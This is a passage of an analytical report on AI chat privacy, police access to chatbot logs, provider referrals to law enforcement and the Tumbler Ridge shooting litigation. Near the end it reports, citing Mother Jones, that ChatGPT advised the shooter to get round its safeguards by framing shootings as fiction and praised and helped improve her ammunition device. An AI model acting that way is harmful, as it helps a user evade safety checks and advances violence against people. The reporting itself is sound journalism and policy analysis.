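*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls both the removal of identities and the protective order "nonsense" as safeguards. This seems too strong for the protective order, which gives the lawyers and their consultants good reason not to try to identify anyone in the chats. It would protect users much less if somebody stole the files.

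### When the police want a chat

Government demands to OpenAI are rising quickly from a low base. OpenAI received 13 requests for the content of chats in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* gives 146 for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Requests for content | Requests for other account data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
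| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Content requests usually take the form of search warrants. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts, but only one of ten emergency requests. A total of 146 requests is tiny for a service that more than a billion people use each week, but it leaves out national security demands, which American law lets companies report only in broad ranges.

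The figures also don't include chats that the police get without asking the provider. The Washington Post found a dozen court cases over two years in which public records cited chatbot transcripts, and many of those transcripts came from searches of people's own devices. One Missouri man let an officer look through his phone without a warrant.

Prosecutors value chats because they can show what someone was thinking. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes an 18-year-old in Virginia who was sentenced in September 2025 to 25 years for first-degree murder. He had asked My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, what would happen if he shot people who came onto his property "with hostile intent".

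In these cases, the police knew whose chats they wanted. The Homeland Security agent in Maine whose warrant application was mentioned earlier started from a prompt instead. A suspect who was allegedly running a child-abuse site had told an undercover agent what he had typed into ChatGPT and what it had answered. The warrant required OpenAI to find the account behind that exchange.

The warrant sought one person, using the prompt to identify them much as a username would, whereas a reverse-prompt warrant would cover everyone who had typed a particular thing. If police investigating a poisoning demanded the accounts of everyone who had asked about a certain toxin, they would mostly get the accounts of students, crime writers and worried parents. American warrants must rest on probable cause and describe specifically what the police may search. It is hard to see how a judge could find probable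 cause against each of those people when their only connection to the crime is that they asked about the toxin.

Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find many. OpenAI's policy requires legal demands to identify the account "unambiguously", which would rule out a reverse search, but a court might not accept that policy as a reason to refuse.

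The closest precedent concerns location data. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court took up a geofence warrant, which had required Google to identify phones near a bank robbery in Virginia. Writing before the decision, Pfefferkorn doubted that any outcome would settle the matter for AI. Many lower courts had narrowly read the Court's last major ruling on digital searches, from 2018, when they dealt with other technologies. Prompts also differ from location records in ways that could help either side. A prompt may reveal more about a person's thoughts, but people choose to type it, whereas a phone can record its location automatically.

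Google's response to geofence warrants may be more useful to AI companies than the case law. After Google began complying with these warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. It then changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. A chatbot provider can't easily do the same if it wants to search its records for patterns of misuse, because the police could use that search too.

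The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants providers to insist on a warrant before handing over any chat. It also asks them to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before disclosing their data so that users can object, and regularly publish counts of the demands they receive. EFF thinks Anthropic could be more precise about requiring a warrant. Advance warning is harder to promise because courts sometimes forbid it and a suspect might destroy evidence.

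### An "AI privilege"

A warrant requirement only limits how the police obtain a chat. A privilege can stop a prosecutor from reading the chat to a jury, and a duty of confidentiality like a doctor's would be needed to stop the company from telling someone else. Chatbot users in the United States have a good claim to the warrant requirement but only a disputed claim to privilege, and they depend largely on companies' promises for confidentiality.

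Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the company was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats. He compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or a doctor. OpenAI would benefit from such a rule, which might have spared it from handing over its logs. The comparison still has some basis, because people ask chatbots questions they would ask a professional if they could afford one.

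Courts have disagreed about what existing law protects. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), federal agents searching a defendant's computer found legal questions he had asked Claude. He said he had planned to share the exchanges with his lawyer. A New York judge rejected his claim of attorney–client privilege because Claude is not an attorney. The judge also found that the exchanges weren't confidential, noting that Anthropic's privacy policy let it disclose users' data to third parties, including the authorities.

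The defendant also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit, and lost on that too. A Michigan judge took a different view the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff was representing herself, and the company she was suing wanted records of how she had used ChatGPT. The judge refused the request because the chatbot was a tool, and using it didn't amount to showing her preparations to an opponent.

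*AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, by the legal scholars Roth and Wexler, argues that the case for protection is stronger than *Heppner* suggests. American courts already extend attorney–client privilege to some conversations with people who aren't lawyers, such as interpreters and accountants, if the client needs them to get legal help. It doesn't matter whether the lawyer or the client brought them in. A defendant whose overworked public defender has little time for him might use a chatbot to organise the facts before they meet, and Roth and Wexler think he should have a chance to show that he needed it to get legal help. They also point out that the federal work-product rules cover material that parties prepare themselves, and argue that the judge in *Heppner* was therefore wrong to reject the work-product argument outright.

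Ira Robbins, a law professor who has written against an AI privilege, says a chat might be protected if a lawyer directed it, but not if a client simply asked a machine for advice. Jonah Perlin, another legal scholar, advises people to hire lawyers who can use the tools for them, which is sensible for those who can pay. A broad privilege would also hide useful evidence. Roth and Wexler agree that courts should be able to see prompts asking how to conceal a killing, so their argument supports protecting some legal preparation, but not everything a person tells a chatbot.

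Even a broad privilege would not stop OpenAI from scanning the man's message or sending it to the police, because privilege governs what courts can demand and admit as evidence. Some American courts have let therapists warn a patient's intended victim while barring them from testifying about the threat at trial, and an AI privilege could work the same way. To prevent the scan, lawmakers would have to restrict what providers may do, or providers would have to adopt confidential processing.

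However, scanning could weaken a claim to privilege. If a court follows *Heppner*, each right a provider reserves to read or share chats is a reason to find that the user's chats were never confidential. Legislators creating a new privilege would therefore need to state that safety monitoring doesn't forfeit it.

### European data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful basis for everything it does with personal data, including storing it. An AI provider may rely on its contract with the user to answer questions, but to detect misuse it would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the user's rights. The principles of data minimisation and storage limitation then allow it to use only the data it needs for that purpose, and to keep them only as long as it needs them. Under these rules,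 Anthropic would need a stronger reason for keeping a safety score for seven years than the chance that it might be useful.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how to apply the legitimate-interests test to AI models in a December 2024 opinion. The company must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and check that people's rights don't outweigh that interest. The board gave a conversational assistant and improved cybersecurity as examples of interests that could qualify. It also said regulators can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine how likely someone is to extract that data from it.

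Italy's data-protection authority went further that month and fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, and had failed to notify the authority of a March 2023 data breach. It also criticised the lack of age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

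Neither the board's opinion nor the Italian decision settled whether a provider may scan everyone's chats for signs of violence or fraud, or how long it may keep what it flags. Safety scanning clearly has a legitimate purpose, so the argument would probably be about necessity, meaning whether a provider could achieve the same purpose with fewer chats, shorter storage or less human review.

### Leaks

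Some of the best-known leaks of chatbot conversations had little to do with providers keeping chats for safety. In the summer of 2025, people found ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. The users had created public links to their chats and ticked a box making them discoverable, in some cases apparently without realising what that meant. OpenAI withdrew the option. That August, Grok users learned that search engines had indexed hundreds of thousands of shared conversations. Better warnings could have prevented most of these leaks, but a shorter retention period for unshared chats would have made no difference.

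Outsiders can obtain stored chats if a provider leaves a database exposed. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys for the company's systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz alerted it, but the researchers could not tell whether anyone else had found it first. An intruder could have read only what DeepSeek had logged there and not yet deleted.

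## When a provider should alert the police or a parent

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She had been describing scenarios of gun violence. Some employees thought her messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police, according to Giansante in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. OpenAI's policy then required signs of "credible and imminent planning" for a police report. The company decided that the case did not meet this standard. It banned the account but did not contact the police.

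On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Six of the eight victims were children. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered her second account only after the police published her name. So the ban had not kept her off ChatGPT, and nobody who could have visited her knew about the ban.

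Later that month, OpenAI told the Canadian government that, after recent changes, it would now refer the same conversations to the police. In the spring, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

Nobody knows whether a report from OpenAI would have prevented the attack. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the shooter well. Officers had made several mental-health calls to her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. They had also seized guns from the household, but the guns' lawful owner petitioned to get them back. A report might have added little to what the police knew, or they might have learned from it that she was describing shootings and had a reason to look again at the guns. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, believes that OpenAI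 had a chance to prevent the killings. The police would have had time to act in the eight months between the flag and the attack, but the effects of any intervention could also have worn off by then.

### What changed in the threshold

The wording of OpenAI's threshold has barely changed. Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes the earlier standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The April 2026 version drops "serious physical" but keeps both "imminent" and "credible". The larger change is that a user no longer has to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to treat the threshold as met.

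An earlier case shows why that matters. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing himself and injuring seven people. Five days earlier, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprinted New York Times report, he had asked ChatGPT how much of an explosive called Tannerite he could legally buy, what calibre of gun would set it off, and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. None of these questions included a target or a date, but together they should worry a reviewer.

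It is less clear how the new threshold would have covered Tumbler Ridge, since an attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. OpenAI may now read "imminent" loosely, or the conversations may have contained more than the public knows. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, would not insist on imminence. She told the Canadian Press that the police should investigate when a company has real concerns about people's safety, according to paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026).

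### Three arrests and a novel

In March 2026, a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship. His messages soon described raping and murdering his former girlfriend, and he wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays USA Today's reporting and court records, says OpenAI alerted the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Officers checked on the woman, who had saved screenshots of threatening and sexual messages he had sent her from several app-generated numbers. She had broken up with him by phone because she was afraid of how he would react.

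He pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking. Under the plea deal, the court withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years of probation.

This referral looks justified because the man had named a real person, and the messages on her phone supported the fear that he was dangerous. Yet OpenAI's reviewers could not have known which parts of his story were true. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, and that his lawyer later said he owned no guns.

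The second case is less clear. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026), a BBC News Brasil report, describes a 36-year-old farmer who told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son. He asked about the effects of toxic substances and wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill them both. OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. The state police received the case on 16 June 2026 and arrested him three days later, a day before they believed he planned to act.

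The farmer spent 54 days in detention. A court then freed him because the police had not finished their investigation and prosecutors had not charged him. He had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. The court ruled on the delay, so his release doesn't show whether he would have carried out the threat, and neither does his arrest. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

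An officer in the Florida case also said that the file contained only the man's side of the conversation. Without the chatbot's replies, an investigator can't tell whether a user raised an idea or was answering a question about it, or whether the chatbot encouraged him. A provider might leave the replies out to disclose as little as possible, but it also has a reason to hide any that reflect badly on its product. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told The New York Times that the company was reluctant to volunteer such evidence.

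In the third case, Anthropic's software flagged the chats of a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. An employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary" (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). That could mean she never intended to act, or only that she didn't expect anyone to read her plans. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, so Anthropic's right to read flagged chats could become part of the case against her.

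A novelist researching a poisoning may ask ChatGPT the same questions as a murderer, and a reviewer may need to see her earlier chapters to tell them apart. But reviewers can't exempt every request presented as fiction. Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. Real names, addresses and timetables are better evidence of whether a threat is real than the user's description of the request.

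### More than two referrals a day

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, it did not disclose which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a specific person, or how many led to an arrest. It also gave no earlier figure for comparison. Governments sent it 146 requests for chat content in the first six months of the year, so OpenAI may now refer users to the police more often than governments request their chats.

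OpenAI says its referrals help to disrupt violent plots. Its announcement supported this with links to news reports about the Brazilian farmer and a cyberstalking case in Florida. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know what the police found in all 200 cases, including how often they found nothing. When real attackers are rare, even careful reviewers can refer many harmless people. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing its error rates.

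### Should the law require a report?

The argument for a legal duty is that once a provider's staff have read a serious threat, they know something the intended victim doesn't. The burden of passing it on is small compared with a death, and the law already expects people in similar positions to act.

The best-known precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they find, or by the standards of their profession should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

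A therapist, though, has met the patient and is trained to assess him, while OpenAI has only text from a stranger. *Tarasoff* also shows that calling the police is not always enough. In the case of the man who typed that he would kill his brother, OpenAI might not know the brother's name, in which case it could not warn the brother directly.

Supporters of a duty to report also point to banks, which must report suspicious transactions. Marple wants a similar system for chatbots. Giansante argues that companies that set their own thresholds, and face no penalty for getting them wrong, will tend to do nothing. Eby wants a national threshold partly because it would protect companies from privacy complaints when they report someone.

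Diab doesn't think the comparison with banks works, because a company reading a chat has to predict behaviour from fragments of language. Professionals who assess threats also look at a person's history and access to weapons, most of which OpenAI can't see. He expects that companies facing penalties for failing to report would report anything ambiguous. People in distress might then stop confiding in chatbots, including some who would otherwise have talked themselves out of violence.

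Laidlaw also worries that the police don't have the capacity to receive every suspicion, and that a loose rule would cover behaviour that isn't a problem. Canada considered a reporting requirement in 2021 and dropped it after a backlash. Laidlaw still wants lawmakers to consider one, as long as they draft it narrowly.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, objects that a duty to report would encourage surveillance. He argues that the same reasoning would extend the duty from chatbots to email, text messages and documents stored online. He would start by requiring companies to publish their thresholds for reporting and how many disclosures they make to the authorities each year. That would have let Canadians debate OpenAI's threshold before the shooting, although publication alone would not have fixed a bad threshold.

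Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has a more basic objection. She has long argued that nobody can build a way into private messages that only well-meaning people can use. Signal's encryption prevents the company from reading users' messages, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), which introduces an interview with her, acknowledges that some people almost certainly use Signal for crimes that nobody at the company can see.

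One reply to the worry about false alarms is that the police should decide which threats are credible. Officers can find out whether the man has a brother, whether he owns a gun and whether anyone has called them to the house before. But someone still has to choose what to send them. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that more reports could overwhelm the police if those reports are not timely, relevant and actionable. A police visit can also do harm. OpenAI has said it worries about how distressing an interrogation can be for someone who meant nothing by their messages.

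A specialist body could screen companies' reports before they reach the police, much as Canada's financial intelligence agency screens reports from banks. Its staff could include people trained to assess threats and would have no product to protect. Diab thinks this would reduce over-reporting, but the body would still depend on companies scanning everyone's chats. He prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with the police and mental-health experts.

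### Why a duty to scan could backfire

In the United States, a law that forced providers to scan chats could make the evidence harder to use. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. If OpenAI scans chats for its own reasons and reports what it finds, the police can generally use the result. But if Congress ordered the scans, a court might treat OpenAI as an agent of the government and the scans as government searches. The government usually needs a warrant to search private communications, and no judge could issue one for hundreds of millions of people who aren't suspected of a crime.

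The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 1989, when it treated drug tests by private railway companies as government searches because federal rules required or encouraged them. The Court upheld those tests as reasonable, but reading everyone's private conversations would be harder to justify. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, therefore thinks a reporting mandate could make things worse.

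The federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem. A provider that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but it doesn't have to search for it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day.

These reports are much more common partly because they require less guesswork. Possessing or sharing the material is usually a crime in itself, and software can match known images automatically, whereas a threat in a chat at most suggests what someone may do later. Providers still make mistakes. In 2022, The New York Times described a San Francisco father whom Google had reported after he photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

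Congress could write a similar rule for violence, requiring a report only after a company's own reviewers had concluded that a user posed a serious danger. Such a law would have covered the Tumbler Ridge case only if its threshold had been lower than OpenAI's was at the time. It would also give companies a reason not to review chats, since a company that reviewed none would have nothing to report.

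### When users may harm themselves

OpenAI's policy on contacting the police covers only harm to others. If a user seems suicidal, ChatGPT refers them to local crisis services, encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that would let an adult user choose a trusted contact, whom the company could notify if the user seemed to need support.

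There are good reasons to treat threats to others differently from suicide risk. A potential murder victim can't agree to the risk and usually doesn't know about it, while someone with suicidal thoughts can still accept help. Armed officers may frighten a suicidal person or make the situation more dangerous. And if people expect a police visit, they may stop talking about suicide. The drawback is that OpenAI may know someone is in grave danger and leave that person to call for help.

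The two kinds of risk also overlap. The man in Florida wrote that he would kill himself after killing his former girlfriend, the Brazilian farmer said he had tried to pay for his own death, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed herself. A reviewer who sees suicidal messages should therefore check whether the user has mentioned anyone else. These cases don't justify reporting every suicidal user, because most suicidal people pose no danger to others.

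### Alerts to parents

OpenAI lets parents link their account to their teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The company says it shares only the information parents need to keep their child safe. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

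An alert to a parent can come earlier than a police referral, and a mistaken one usually does less damage. But it works only if the family has linked the accounts, and a teenager who wants privacy can open another account. An alert can also be dangerous if home isn't safe. For example, a girl who tells ChatGPT that her father hits her could be in more danger if he receives the alert.

To treat teenagers differently, OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour, and keeps checking as new signals arrive. Adults misclassified as teenagers can confirm their age through a company called Persona. ChatGPT is also starting to withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when their questions look harmless.

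Some people want stricter limits on minors' use of AI. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, recommended in 2025 that nobody under 18 use AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. That October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed banning these companions for minors and making chatbot companies verify users' ages. The chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and nearby Prince George have called for a ban on AI tools for children under 16. Giansante replies that a ban would be hard to enforce, would take useful tools away from students, and would not settle what a company must do when it detects a threat.

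Privacy groups such as the EFF object that age checks affect everyone, because adults have to prove they are not children. Providers can predict age from behaviour instead of asking everyone for a passport, but this requires analysing every user's behaviour. Identity documents collected for age checks can also leak. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled appeals about age.

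### New laws and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission, according to its full title in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). As introduced, it would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety advocacy group, says the bill's effect will depend on the details. Its protocol requirement is less specific than the threshold for reporting to police that Eby asked for in February.

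In the United States, the Stored Communications Act doesn't require providers to report threats of violence. Since January 2026, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has required operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. It also requires extra safeguards for users the operator knows are minors, such as regular reminders to take a break. Clubic's *C'est inédit dans l'IA* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general opened a joint investigation of OpenAI in June 2026.

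Courts may decide what OpenAI owed the people of Tumbler Ridge before legislators do. By September 2026, survivors, witnesses and bereaved families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman in California, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's government sued the same month. It alleges that the company designed an unsafe product and that its leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports.

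The complaint about how ChatGPT answered the shooter is separate from the complaint that OpenAI did not alert the police. Mother Jones reported in November that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device the shooter made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. If that is true, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by making the model refuse, without contacting the police.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. In *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, Weichel (2026) quotes the company's argument that the case involves the province's policing, mental-health care, gun laws and schools. OpenAI is also fighting an investigation in the province, where it has gone to court to challenge the privacy commissioner's order to produce documents about the shooting,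 according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs on 8 December, but withheld conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued that the Stored Communications Act was one reason to keep the logs sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. A ruling that the Act doesn't apply would have gone further, because it would also have lifted the Act's limits on what OpenAI may voluntarily disclose to the police.
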